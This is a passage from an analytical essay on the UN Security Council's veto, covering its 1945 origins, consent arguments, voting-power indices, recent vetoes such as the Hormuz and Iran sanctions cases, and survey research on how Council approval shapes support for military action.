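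In *Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable of 11 June, Evatt noted that his amendment needed a two-thirds majority and predicted that "under great pressure most countries will yield and hope for improvement in the future". He added that this hope was a poor one because later amendments to the Charter would be subject to the veto. He promised to press the matter to a vote without endangering the Charter.

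Evatt's amendment, which would have removed the veto from peaceful settlement, failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 delegations abstaining and five absent. He noted that Belgium, Canada and India had declared support for Australia's general position and then abstained. The committee approved the Yalta formula by 30 votes to 2, with Colombia and Cuba voting against and 15 delegations abstaining.

The conference adopted texts by two-thirds of the votes cast. If the fifteen abstainers had voted no, the veto formula would have had 30 votes out of 47, two short of the two-thirds needed. So the smaller states could have blocked the veto, but they chose not to, and doing so might well have prevented the UN from being created. They had also won changes to the Charter. In *Evatt to Makin* (1945), Evatt counted 26 of Australia's 38 original amendments as adopted, adopted in principle or made unnecessary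 by other changes. On 25 June the full conference approved the Charter unanimously.

### The defence from consent

For defenders of the Council, this history matters less than what came after it:

1. A state that freely accepts a treaty must keep all of its terms, including those it disliked.
2. Every UN member has accepted the Charter, which names the five and gives them the veto.
3. So the five hold their position by the agreement of every other member.

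This is hard to fault as a legal claim. International law treats a treaty as void if one state obtained it by threatening force, but Connally threatened only to stay out. The moral claim that consent gives the five a right to decide, and not merely a legal power, requires more. The states that consented should have had a tolerable alternative, and the governments that signed should have had some authority to speak for their people. It would also help if the members could reconsider their consent.

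The alternative in 1945 was no UN, or perhaps an alliance of the great powers without one. That made Connally's terms harsh, but a government that refuses to join an organization on terms it dislikes does not deprive others of anything. About three-quarters of today's members, however, joined after the conference and could not negotiate the terms. Most of these were not independent when it met. Because the Council must recommend every new member, each of the five could also veto their applications.

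Staying out of the UN would not have put them beyond the Council's reach either. Under Article 2(6), the UN is to ensure that non-members also follow its principles as far as peace and security require. In 1950 the Council recommended force against North Korea, which did not join until 1991. If the state with the data centre had never signed the Charter, the Council could still have authorized a coalition to take the centre's chips. David Hume made a similar objection to basing a government's authority on tacit consent. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he compared a subject who stays in his country to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who could leave only by jumping into the sea.

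Hume's comparison is too strong for some states. Switzerland stayed out of the UN until 2002 and prospered. Membership gave a poor, newly independent country recognition, a vote in the Assembly and access to aid, so it had much more to lose by staying out. It was more like a customer who signs the only electricity company's standard contract. The signature shows that the customer would rather have electricity than go without, and it is a reason to pay the bill, but it doesn't show that the terms are fair.

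Some signatories also had a weaker mandate than others. India signed in 1945 while still under British rule, and the Ukrainian and Byelorussian Soviet republics signed as separate states although Moscow governed both. Most of Africa had no delegation. According to James, the most prominent figure from sub-Saharan Africa was Jan Smuts, the prime minister of a white minority government in South Africa. Buchanan and Keohane object to state consent because many governments don't represent their citizens, and this objection therefore applied from the start.

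This objection applies less to countries that joined after independence under popular governments. Swiss voters rejected UN membership by about three to one in 1986, then approved it with about 55 per cent in 2002. But it would be odd if the five permanent members had the right to decide for Switzerland but not for a neighbouring dictatorship whose people were never asked. If the Council's authority rested on popular consent, it would be strongest over democracies and weakest over many of the states the Council is most likely to coerce.

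### The amendment rule

The objection about reconsidering is the hardest to answer, because each permanent member can block any change to the Charter. Under Article 108, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly and then ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. A permanent member can let a Council resolution pass by abstaining, but it has to ratify an amendment for the amendment to take effect. Article 109 provides for a conference to review the whole Charter. No permanent member can veto the calling of this conference, but any changes it proposes need the same ratifications.

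The smaller states had won a promise that the Assembly would consider a review conference by its tenth annual session. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold one "at an appropriate time", but it has not yet done so. *Australian Delegation United Nations to Department of External Affairs*, a 1946 cable, records that the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko had already opposed any amendment and described the unanimity of the five as the backbone of the organization's existence. A New Zealand delegation report in the National Library of New Zealand describes an early Assembly debate in which the great majority of members expressed dislike of the veto.

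The smaller states signed the Charter knowing that the veto would be permanent, because Evatt had told them that the amendment rule would make it so. But someone can knowingly agree to an arrangement and later have good reason to want to leave it, and the longer the arrangement lasts, the less the original agreement can justify it. Most people would be troubled by a partnership that one partner could never dissolve or renegotiate, even if everyone had read the contract.

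UN members can at least leave. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, partly because the Americans disliked the proposed versions. At their delegation's meeting on 8 June, Senator Arthur Vandenberg pointed out that a right to withdraw over an unwelcome amendment would be useless to the United States, which could veto the amendment. The conference instead recorded an understanding that the UN would not compel a state to stay in certain cases, including when an amendment is adopted by the required majority but fails to get the ratifications it needs. So if one of the five blocked a reform that two-thirds of the Assembly had passed, other members would have an agreed ground for leaving, but they could not keep the UN and remove the veto.

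### What states do

The best reply to these objections is based on how states have behaved since. More than 140 have joined the UN, and only Indonesia has ever announced its withdrawal. It left in 1965 because Malaysia, with which it was in conflict, had taken an elected seat on the Council, not because of the veto, and it returned the next year.

States also compete hard for elected seats, although these carry no veto and last only two years. Evatt's own country, Australia, was among the first to do so. A United Nations record of the first Council election, in 1946, shows that Australia led Canada by 27 votes to 23 in one ballot for the last seat, which it went on to win. So many governments would be unlikely to compete this hard if the Council were merely an instrument of the five permanent members.

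Saudi Arabia was an exception. In October 2013 it won a seat for the first time and refused it the next day, complaining of double standards and of the Council's failure to act on Syria and the Palestinians. Jordan took the seat.

This behaviour is good evidence that governments prefer the UN with the veto to no UN, and that they think a Council seat is worth having. It is weaker evidence that they accept the position of the five permanent members as rightful. Many of the states that campaign for elected seats also campaign to limit the veto, just as politicians stand for parliament under electoral rules they have promised to change, because that is where decisions get made. But the behaviour does rebut the claim that the five impose themselves on an unwilling world, since a government that seriously thought the Council had no right to decide would have little reason to spend years seeking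 a place on it.

### Changes of membership since 1945

The amendment rule has allowed one change to the Council's size. By the early 1960s decolonization had more than doubled the UN's membership, and the new African and Asian members wanted more elected seats. In December 1963 the Assembly voted by 97 to 11, with four abstentions, to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raise the majority from seven votes to nine. Of the five permanent members, only China voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified by August 1965, when the change took effect, apparently because none of them wanted to be the one that refused the new members. A large majority can therefore sometimes shame the five into ratifying, though this amendment left their own seats and vetoes intact. No proposal to change those has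 succeeded so far.

Two of the five permanent seats have changed hands without an amendment to the UN Charter. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government held China's seat in 1945 and kept it after losing the civil war and retreating to Taiwan in 1949. In October 1971 the General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions and the United States opposed, to recognize the government in Beijing as China's only lawful representative. No permanent member could veto the decision because the Assembly treated it as a question of who represented an existing member. In effect, a majority of ordinary members chose which government would hold a permanent seat, over the objections of the government that held it.

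Russia took over the Soviet Union's permanent seat without a vote. On 24 December 1991, as the Soviet Union was dissolving, President Boris Yeltsin wrote to the Secretary-General that Russia would continue the Soviet membership, including the Council seat. Most of the other former Soviet republics, including Ukraine, had agreed to support this three days earlier, and no member formally objected. Ukraine has challenged the succession since the 2022 invasion. In 1992 Serbia and Montenegro made a similar claim to continue the membership of the collapsed Yugoslavia, but the Council and the Assembly refused it and told them to apply as a new member. The two cases differed legally, since Russia had the other republics' support and Serbia and Montenegro did not. But it surely helped that Russia had nuclear weapons and that nobody wanted to reopen the question of permanent seats.

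"Self-appointed" accurately describes how the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union got their seats. They wrote themselves into the draft and made their participation depend on the veto. The term is less accurate for France and Nationalist China, which got their seats largely because others sponsored them, and it is wrong for the government in Beijing, which the General Assembly seated. It is also wrong if it means that the other states never agreed, since they voted for the Charter when they had enough votes to block it. Critics could more accurately call the five self-perpetuating, because other states consented once, on joining, to a list of permanent members that they can't shorten unless all five agree.

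## How much power does the veto give the five, and how have they used it?

Suppose for now that each of the Council's fifteen members either supports a draft or doesn't. The supporters can then form 2^15, or 32,768, different coalitions. To pass a resolution, a coalition needs all five permanent members and at least four of the ten elected ones. The elected members can form 1,024 groups, of which 176 have fewer than four members. That leaves 848 coalitions that can pass a resolution, or 2.6 per cent of the total.

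If any nine votes out of fifteen were enough, 9,949 coalitions, or 30.4 per cent of all possible ones, could pass a resolution. The veto rules out more than nine-tenths of these. These percentages don't predict how often drafts pass. Most drafts that reach a vote do pass, because sponsors negotiate first and usually avoid tabling a draft that will fail.

### Two measures of voting power

In 1954 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure each member's share of the power. Suppose the fifteen members join a coalition one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose arrival lets the coalition pass a resolution. A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

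An elected member is pivotal only if it stands ninth in line, behind all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected ones. It stands ninth in one-fifteenth of all possible orders. In those orders, 3,003 different groups of eight can stand ahead of it, and 84 of them include all five permanent members. So its index is 1/15 × 84/3,003, or about 0.0019. The ten elected members together have about 0.019 out of a total of 1, and the five permanent members share the rest equally, at about 0.196 each. On this measure a permanent member has about 105 times as much power as an elected one.

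The same calculation gives the five 98.7 per cent of the power in the original eleven-member Council and 98.1 per cent after the 1965 enlargement. Adding four elected seats therefore reduced their share by about 0.6 percentage points.

The lawyer John Banzhaf published a different index in 1965. It counts how often a member could make a passing coalition fail by leaving it. A permanent member could do so in all 848 passing coalitions, but an elected member could do so only in the 84 coalitions of exactly nine that include it, the five permanent members and three other elected members. Adding up these counts for all fifteen members gives 5 × 848 + 10 × 84 = 5,080. A permanent member's share is 848/5,080, or about 0.167, and an elected member's is 84/5,080, or about 0.017, so the ratio on this index is only about 10.

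The ratios differ because Banzhaf counts every coalition equally, while Shapley and Shubik give far more weight to very large ones. A given permanent member comes last in one order out of fifteen, and it is then always pivotal because nothing can pass without it. That case alone accounts for a third of its Shapley-Shubik index. An elected member that comes last is never pivotal, since the resolution has already passed. Banzhaf's index suits the question of how often one vote would change the result if the others voted at random. Shapley and Shubik's comes from a theory of how players would divide a prize, so it suits a Council whose members trade concessions, though its ratio of 105 is hardly a precise measure of influence in practice.

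In this simple form, neither index accounts for abstention. If all five permanent members vote yes, a draft needs the votes of four elected members, and each permanent member that abstains raises that number by one. If all five abstain, nine of the ten elected members must vote yes. A permanent member's abstention therefore makes the elected members' votes more valuable.

The indices also assume that elected members vote independently. Any seven of them can defeat a draft by withholding their votes, since that leaves only eight of the nine votes needed. If seven agreed always to vote together, their bloc would have a veto like each of the five, and the other three elected members would never affect the outcome. The bloc's Shapley-Shubik index would then be 1/6, the same as each permanent member's, compared with a total of about 0.013 for the same seven voting separately. Elected members come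 from different regions and seldom stay united for long, but in 2003 the United States and Britain failed to find nine votes for a resolution on invading Iraq, which France had also threatened to veto.

The same arithmetic shows that a permanent member can block more easily than it can act. It can defeat any of the 848 passing coalitions by leaving, but by joining it can rescue only 848 of the 31,920 that fail. It can't order sanctions or send troops on the Council's behalf unless the other four allow it and enough elected members agree. The direct effect of a veto is therefore to prevent an authorization rather than to produce a wrongful one.

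This weakens one part of the oligarchy charge, because a target is in less danger when each of the five can block the Council than it would be if each could command it. But a veto may still harm the people whom an authorized mission would have protected, and a state that a permanent member protects can coerce its neighbours without fear of the Council.

### Eighty years of vetoes

In the Council's first quarter-century the Soviet Union cast nearly all the vetoes, many of them against membership applications from countries it expected to side with the West. The United States cast its first in March 1970, when it joined Britain in blocking a draft resolution on white-ruled Southern Rhodesia. Between 1970 and 1990 the United States used the veto 60 times and the Soviet Union ten, as newly independent states brought complaints about Israel and South Africa to the Council.

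From 1991 to November 2026, Russia used the veto on 43 occasions, the United States on 26 and China on 20. Other totals differ slightly because one occasion can cover several drafts. Britain and France haven't used theirs since December 1989, when they helped the United States block a draft on its invasion of Panama. All five have the same score on either index, so the differences in how often they veto come from their interests and their diplomacy.

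Most vetoes since 1991 have protected a few friendly governments. The United States cast 26, of which 23 concerned Israel or the Palestinians, including several against drafts demanding a ceasefire in Gaza. Russia cast 18 on Syria, whose government it was helping to fight a civil war for much of that time. China joined Russia in ten of those. It has used its veto without Russia only twice since 1991, against UN missions in Guatemala and Macedonia, countries that both had dealings with Taiwan.

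Permanent members also use the veto to protect themselves. Britain and France vetoed drafts on their Suez operation in 1956, and within a week the Soviet Union vetoed one on its intervention in Hungary. It did the same over Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1980. The United States vetoed drafts on its invasion of Grenada in 1983 and on its support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua.

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it vetoed a draft resolution that deplored the invasion and demanded a withdrawal. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. Russia's ambassador chaired the meeting because Russia held the Council's monthly rotating presidency. The sponsors had already removed a reference to Chapter VII in the hope that China would abstain, so the draft would not have authorized force or sanctions.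 Other states could still arm Ukraine and cut their own trade with Russia, but without a Council embargo, India and China could keep buying Russian oil.

A veto can also end measures that the Council adopted years earlier. In March 2024 Russia blocked the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea. The draft resolution would have extended the panel's mandate until 30 April 2025, according to the UN. The sanctions themselves remained in force. The panel had been investigating reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons, so the veto ended an inquiry into Russia's own conduct. Eleven governments later set up their own monitoring team, but it has no Council mandate.

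The public list of vetoes omits threatened ones, which may lead sponsors to drop a draft, as with Iraq in 2003, or never write one. The Council also chooses its candidate for Secretary-General in private, after polls in which permanent members can signal a veto. According to The Times of Israel's *Emirati UN chief candidate Nusseibeh said to draw just one objection* (2026), the frontrunner, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, again drew two negative votes from permanent members that November. In another respect, the list exaggerates obstruction, because sponsors sometimes call a vote on a draft they know will fail to make an opponent veto it in public.

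### The Strait of Hormuz draft

On 7 April 2026 China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on the Strait of Hormuz that Bahrain had submitted on behalf of the Gulf states. About a fifth of the world's oil travels through the strait, and Iran had been attacking merchant ships there since the United States and Israel went to war with it in February. The UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) records eleven votes in favour, two against and abstentions by Colombia and Pakistan.

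The defeated draft would not have authorized force. It strongly encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts, including naval escorts, and to deter attempts to close the strait. It demanded that Iran stop attacking merchant ships, found that Iran's actions threatened international peace, and said the Council was ready to consider further measures against anyone who obstructed navigation. Navies escorting tankers would have had political encouragement but no new right to use force. Iran might have been legally bound to stop, since the Council can make binding demands without citing Chapter VII, but lawyers would have argued about whether this demand was binding.

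The first version was far stronger. According to Security Council Report's *Middle East Crisis* (2026), it invoked Chapter VII and let states use "all necessary means" to keep the strait open. After China and Russia objected, Bahrain removed the reference to Chapter VII but kept the permission to use force. China and Russia objected again, as did France and Greece, which wanted the mandate limited to defence. Bahrain changed the wording to "all defensive means necessary", then dropped the authorization altogether in the final version. *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026) explains that the sponsors had hoped a weaker text would persuade China and Russia to abstain.

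So the authorization had been removed from the draft before the vote. A voting index would record one defeat on 7 April, but much of the veto's effect came during those two weeks of redrafting. France's role also shows that a permanent member may use its position to narrow a mandate without wanting to defeat it.

Russia's ambassador nevertheless called the final text "a blank check to continue aggressive actions", according to the UN (2026). That description fit the first version better. But the final text didn't say how states might deter a closure, and one of the states most likely to try to deter one was already fighting Iran. The suspicion of vague wording had some basis, since the United States had relied on an old resolution to invade Iraq in 2003. China's ambassador told the General Assembly that resolutions must not lend "a veneer of legitimacy" to unauthorized operations, the UN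 reported.

The veto kept the Council's name off those operations without stopping them. The American blockade of Iran's ports began that same month.

### The reverse veto

In *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993), the legal scholar David Caron drew attention to what he called the reverse veto, a permanent member's power to block the end of a measure. If the Council imposes sanctions without an expiry date, it needs another resolution to lift them, and any of the five can veto that. A single government can therefore keep a coercive measure going after the other fourteen members have changed their minds, whereas any other veto can only prevent coercion.

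Iraq is the clearest example. The Council imposed a near-total trade embargo after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and later made lifting it depend mainly on Iraq's disarmament. During the 1990s France and Russia pressed for relief, but the United States and Britain refused to lift the embargo. They had a reason in Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors, but American officials also suggested that sanctions should last as long as Saddam Hussein stayed in power, a condition the Council had never set. The Council lifted most of the sanctions only in May 2003, after American and British forces had overthrown him.

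The reverse veto matters to anyone who defends the Council's authority by pointing to its high threshold for action, because a measure has to meet that threshold only when it is adopted. The 1990 embargo required at least nine votes and no veto. By 1998 the members no longer agreed on it, but it stayed in force. If the Council embargoed chips for the data centre in the opening example, one permanent member could likewise keep the embargo in place after the host had deleted the model.

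An expiry date prevents a permanent member hostile to the target from keeping a measure in force by vetoing its end. But the measure then needs a fresh majority at each renewal, and any permanent member friendly to the target can veto the renewal. In August 2023 Russia vetoed the renewal of sanctions on Mali, whose military government had turned to Russian mercenaries. As a middle course, Caron suggested that the resolution creating a measure could set a different voting rule for ending it.

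Both sides in the Hormuz talks seem to have understood why an end date mattered. Bahrain's first draft allowed force "until such time as the Council decides otherwise", which would have let the United States, which was fighting in the area, veto any attempt to end the authorization. Several members objected to the open-ended duration. Bahrain at one stage added a limit of at least six months, then removed it while bargaining over other parts of the text.

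When a mission's mandate has an expiry date, a veto can produce a result that nobody voting for a draft intends. The UN had kept a mission in Western Sahara since 1991, originally to prepare a referendum on the future of the territory, most of which Morocco controls. In October 2026 the United States proposed to end the mission the following April and to endorse autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty. Russia vetoed this on 30 October, then proposed a one-year extension, which got three votes in favour and eleven abstentions, according to Arab News' *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions*. With no new mandate, the old one expired the next day, months before the mission would have closed under the US plan. The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* cites local reports that the mission had begun to wind down on 1 November.

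### The Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, included the most elaborate attempt to control who could veto what. Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme, and the Council ended its earlier sanctions in resolution 2231. The United States and its European allies feared that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto new sanctions, so they obtained a clause under which the Council would vote on whether to keep the old sanctions lifted rather than on whether to reimpose them.

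Global Issues' *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (2025) explains the mechanism set out in paragraph 11 of the resolution. A participant in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was in significant breach. The Council then had thirty days to vote on a draft to *continue* the relief. If it failed to adopt one, the old sanctions returned automatically.

Keeping the relief required nine votes and no veto, the same threshold that imposing sanctions normally requires. The United States, Britain or France could each bring sanctions back by vetoing the draft. Germany was also a participant and could start the process, but without a permanent seat it needed another country's veto or at least seven members to withhold support. Russia's veto could not protect Iran, because a Russian "no" would only have helped to defeat the relief. The clause was due to lapse with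 the rest of resolution 2231 on 18 October 2025.

The United States tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal. It argued that it could still do so because the Council resolution endorsing the deal named it as a participant. Thirteen other Council members disagreed, the Council's president took no action, and almost nobody treated the sanctions as restored. The drafters had removed the veto from the decision to restore sanctions, but had not said who would decide whether a notification triggering that process was valid.

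Britain, France and Germany made their own notification on 28 August 2025, and nobody denied that all three had remained in the deal. On 19 September a draft to continue the sanctions relief won four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, with nine against and two abstentions. Russia and China then proposed extending the deal and its resolution for six months to leave time for talks, but that draft failed by the same vote on 26 September. Neither draft came near the nine votes it needed, so no permanent member had to use its veto. The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time on the night of 27 September, which is why some accounts date their return to the 27th and others to the 28th.

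Russia and China say that none of this was legally valid. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN (2025) set out one of their arguments, that the Europeans had skipped the deal's dispute procedure, which allowed 35 days to settle a complaint before anyone went to the Council. The deal did expect a participant to describe its efforts to exhaust that procedure first. The Europeans answer that they started it in January 2020 and that years of talks failed. Their reading seems stronger, since the test in paragraph 11 is whether the notifying state believes there has been a significant breach. According to a June 2026 UN account, the Secretariat also treats the sanctions as restored. But the Secretariat can't give a binding ruling on the matter, and no international court has given one.

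The clause also left Russia and China able to obstruct the committees and expert panels that oversee sanctions. The committees work by consensus, and the panels need members whom the Council's members accept. Before the sanctions returned, Security Council Report (2025) noted that some analysts expected the two countries to challenge the revived Iran committee. By September 2026 the committee still had no chair. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reports, citing diplomats, that Russia and China had also rejected all eight experts whom the Secretariat proposed in April.

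On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to renew the Iran panel's mandate for one year. Eleven members supported it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), Russia also objected to holding the meeting, because in its view the Iranian nuclear question had left the Council's agenda with resolution 2231. Russia could not veto the meeting, since agendas are a procedural matter.

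The draft would not have imposed new sanctions, and its defeat did not lift any. The experts' job was to investigate breaches, report on evasion and advise the committee. Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) lists an asset freeze, a ban on arms deals and penalties aimed at Iran's ballistic missiles among the measures they would have monitored. The American delegate said that the experts would have exposed forbidden cooperation between Iran and its partners. Russia has used Iranian-designed drones against Ukraine, so it had an interest in the result. But the panel had no members and was not investigating anyone, so the immediate loss was smaller than in the North Korean case, where a working panel had to stop.

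Two weeks later, Britain's ambassador told the General Assembly that the sanctions were still "binding on every Member State" (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). A government that sells Iran missiles breaches Article 25 of the Charter if she is right, but breaches no Council resolution if Russia is right. Each government can act on its own view, and the committee that should deal with breaches can't meet without a chair.

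## What does the Council's approval tell everyone else?

In early 2003 the United States and Britain had enough troops around Iraq to invade it, but they first spent weeks seeking nine votes in the Council. The Council could neither supply soldiers nor stop the invasion. Both governments, especially Britain's, sought the votes partly for legal reasons, but legality doesn't explain why sponsors of resolutions usually try for more than the nine votes they need. According to Mikulaschek's *Cueing Foreign Elite Consensus or Divisions* (2017), the Council adopted 89 per cent of its resolutions unanimously between 1989 and 2014.

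Governments also seek approval more often than they used to. International organizations authorized 8 per cent of American uses of force during the Cold War and 32 per cent between 1989 and 1998, according to figures Mikulaschek cites.

### Why governments want approval

In an early and influential paper, *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations* (1966), the American political scientist Inis Claude argued that rulers want others to see their power as rightful, partly because they then meet less resistance. He argued that they had come to look to the UN for this approval. He considered the approval a political judgment that governments make by voting, and he didn't assume they would vote wisely. Much of his evidence came from the General Assembly, where newly independent states were using their majority to discredit colonial rule.

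Claude explained what governments were asking for, but not why anyone should care what this particular group of states thinks. Erik Voeten tried to explain that in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force* (2005). He doubts that governments defer to the Council as they would to a court, since it bargains in private and treats similar cases differently. He thinks its approval matters because it shows that the powers agree on how far a superpower may go.

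No single state can restrain a superpower, but many states could do so together by refusing it bases, money and troops. But they disagree about which of its actions deserve resistance, and a state that resists alone suffers badly for it. They need a test that everyone can observe, and the Council's approval provides one. If the superpower has approval, other states cooperate or stay out of the way. If it acts without approval, each of them has some reason to expect that others will object too. The superpower accepts this limit because it values their cooperation. On this account, approval reassures people that a war won't set the great powers against each other, whether or not they believe the war is just.

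Turkey's behaviour in the two wars against Iraq fits this account. Matsumura and Tago (2019), in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, point out that Turkey let the American-led coalition use its territory in 1991, when the Council had authorized force, and refused in 2003, when it had not. But the Turkish parliament came within three votes of agreeing in 2003, and Turkey was worried about what the war would mean for the Kurds on its border.

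Alexander Thompson argues in *Channels of Power* (2009) that foreign leaders and foreign publics learn different things from the Council's approval. Leaders want to know what the intervening state intends. A state that goes through the Council loses time, surprise and freedom of action, and a government planning a conquest would be less willing to accept those losses. Leaders can therefore take the state's willingness as a sign that its aims are limited. Ordinary people abroad know much less about the crisis, so they treat the Council's decision as a second opinion on whether the war is a good idea.

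The value of a second opinion depends on who gives it, a point Terrence Chapman developed in *Securing Approval* (2011). The public learns little when states that usually oppose a government oppose it again, but their support is surprising and therefore informative. For the same reason, the public learns more from opposition by the government's friends than from their support.

### A worked example

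Suppose a citizen thinks the probability that the AI model in the opening example is a real threat, rather than a false alarm, is 0.5. One permanent member is an ally of the government that wants to seize the chips. It approves action against 95 per cent of real threats, but also against 70 per cent of false alarms, because it likes to support its ally. Another permanent member, a rival of that government, approves action against only 40 per cent of real threats and 5 per cent of false alarms. These figures are invented.

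Bayes' rule gives the probability that the threat is real once the citizen has seen a member's vote. If the friend approves, the calculation is:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.58

If the rival approves, the probability that the threat is real is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 0.89, since the two 0.5s cancel out. The rival refuses to act against 60 per cent of real threats and 95 per cent of false ones, so if it refuses, the probability is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95), or 0.39. If the friend refuses, the probability is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or 0.14.

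| Probability that the threat is real | If it approves | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Rival | 0.89 | 0.39 |

The rival's approval is much stronger evidence than its refusal, and this doesn't depend on the particular figures. The citizen's possible beliefs after the vote, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the 0.5 she started with. The rival approves only 22.5 per cent of the time, so its approval can change her belief a lot, while its refusal, which she mostly expected, can change it only a little.

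If the two members judge independently, she can combine their votes. The probability rises to 0.92 if both approve, but it is 0.46, close to where she started, if the friend approves and the rival vetoes. A government whose draft has met a predictable veto might therefore keep most of its public support.

Approval is evidence of a real threat only if a member's vote depends on whether the threat is real. A rival that approved 40 per cent of all proposals regardless of the evidence would leave the citizen's estimate of the probability that the threat is real at 0.5. So would one that approved because it wanted to be rid of the target's AI industry.

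### What the surveys found

Several researchers have tested these ideas by describing the same imaginary crisis to randomly chosen groups of people. They change only what the Council or another body decided, then compare how many people in each group support a war.

In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) report an early experiment about a possible American intervention in East Timor. Endorsements raised support among Americans who valued the endorsing institution and among those who lacked confidence in the president. Thompson's account would predict the result for the second group, because another opinion is most useful to people who distrust the president's.

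Mikulaschek surveyed 3,824 American adults through Amazon's MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. When the scenario was a country invading its neighbour, 75 per cent favoured American military action if the Council had authorized it unanimously. Support was about 65 per cent if three small states had voted against, 62 per cent if Russia had vetoed the authorization, and 54 per cent if the Council had refused because most countries were opposed. When the scenario was a genocide, the figures were 85, 79, 76 and 74 per cent, in the same order.

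A resolution that passed over objections did only slightly better with respondents than one that Russia had vetoed, even though only the first would make the war lawful. Mikulaschek concludes that respondents were reacting to whether foreign leaders agreed. This would help explain why sponsors want unanimity. Unanimity may also help sponsors later, because respondents were less likely to blame their own government for a war that went badly if the Council had approved it unanimously (20 per cent) than if Russia had vetoed it (34 per cent).

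However, the three dissenting states in the invasion scenario were the ones near the attacked country. Respondents may have thought the neighbours knew something they didn't, so opposition from three distant states might have reduced support for the war less. The percentages also don't show how a veto compares with silence, because the study measures every effect against unanimous approval.

Matsumura and Tago tested Chapman's theory more directly, with two surveys in Japan. They told respondents about a massacre in an oil-producing Middle Eastern country and an American request for authorization to intervene, and varied which permanent member vetoed it. In the first survey, of 1,973 people in 2014, 52 per cent supported the American intervention after full Council approval. Support was 51 per cent after a Russian veto and 48 per cent after a Chinese one, but 41 per cent after a British veto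 and 38 per cent after a French one. In the second survey, of 1,251 people in 2018, a French veto reduced support from 63 to 45 per cent.

The results for vetoes match the worked example, in which a friend's refusal does far more damage than a rival's, but the results for approval don't. Full approval includes Russia's vote, so on the figures above it should have been much more persuasive than a resolution Russia had blocked, yet support was only one percentage point higher. In the second survey, reminding one group that China and Russia rarely approve such requests made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people pay more attention to bad news than to good. Another possibility is that Japanese respondents don't think a Russian vote depends on the facts.

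In the same study, the Council's decision changed people's views on whether the war was legal and legitimate, and on whether it served international society or American interests. It hardly changed their expectations of the war's cost, length or death toll. This is evidence against theories that the public infers a war's likely costs from the Council's approval. But the Japanese public may be unusually responsive to the Council as a source of legitimacy, because Japan has a pacifist constitution and a long record of trust in the UN.

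Tago and Ikeda's *An ‘A’ for Effort* (2013), an earlier Japanese experiment, also found that Chinese and Russian vetoes did little to change opinion of an American war. Jonathan Chu reads the experiment as showing that a government can gain support abroad by seeking the Council's approval, even if it doesn't get it.

Chu's own results are the strongest challenge to defenders of the Council. In *Social Cues* (2025), Chu asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about a humanitarian intervention. Support was 26.4 percentage points higher when only NATO backed it than when both NATO and the Council opposed it. Adding the Council's approval to NATO's raised support by another 4.3 points, too little to rule out chance. In a second survey, of 408 people, NATO's endorsement raised support by 15.7 points on average and the Council's by 6.

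Chu explains this by arguing that people follow the groups they identify with, and that Americans see NATO as a community of fellow democracies. The effect was larger among respondents who felt friendly towards NATO's members. Similar experiments in Japan gave similar results. In Egypt neither NATO nor the Council made a significant difference, but the Arab League did.

The informational theory can explain part of this. Suppose NATO is the friend and the Council includes the rival. In the worked example, the probability is about 0.10 if both refuse and 0.46 if only the friend approves. The theory therefore predicts a large effect for NATO's approval compared with its opposition. But the Council's approval should then have raised support by at least as much again, and it barely raised it.

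The few polls from actual crises show a similar pattern. Chu reports that 57 per cent of Americans supported intervening in Bosnia, which both NATO and the Council had approved, and 53 per cent supported intervening in Kosovo, which only NATO had approved. Support was 74 per cent for Somalia and only 34 per cent for Haiti, both of which the Council had approved, so other features of a war can easily matter more than the Council's vote. Chu's findings concern humanitarian wars, and terrorism may be different. *Validating Threat* (Recchia and Chu, 2021) argues that an international organization's approval helps persuade people to join a coalition against terrorists by confirming that the threat is serious. An AI model that might help people build weapons is more like a terrorist threat than a famine or a massacre.

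Politicians at home can also offset the effect of the Council's decision. Duck of Minerva, a blog by scholars of international relations, describes an experiment in which support from both parties' leaders in Congress made up for the Council's refusal to authorize ground troops. The local population's consent also matters. According to ELAC's *A Matter of Principle* (2026), a summary of research from an Oxford institute on ethics and war, Americans are significantly more willing to support an intervention if the local population consents, even when the mission is cheap and likely to succeed.

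### What governments say about the Council

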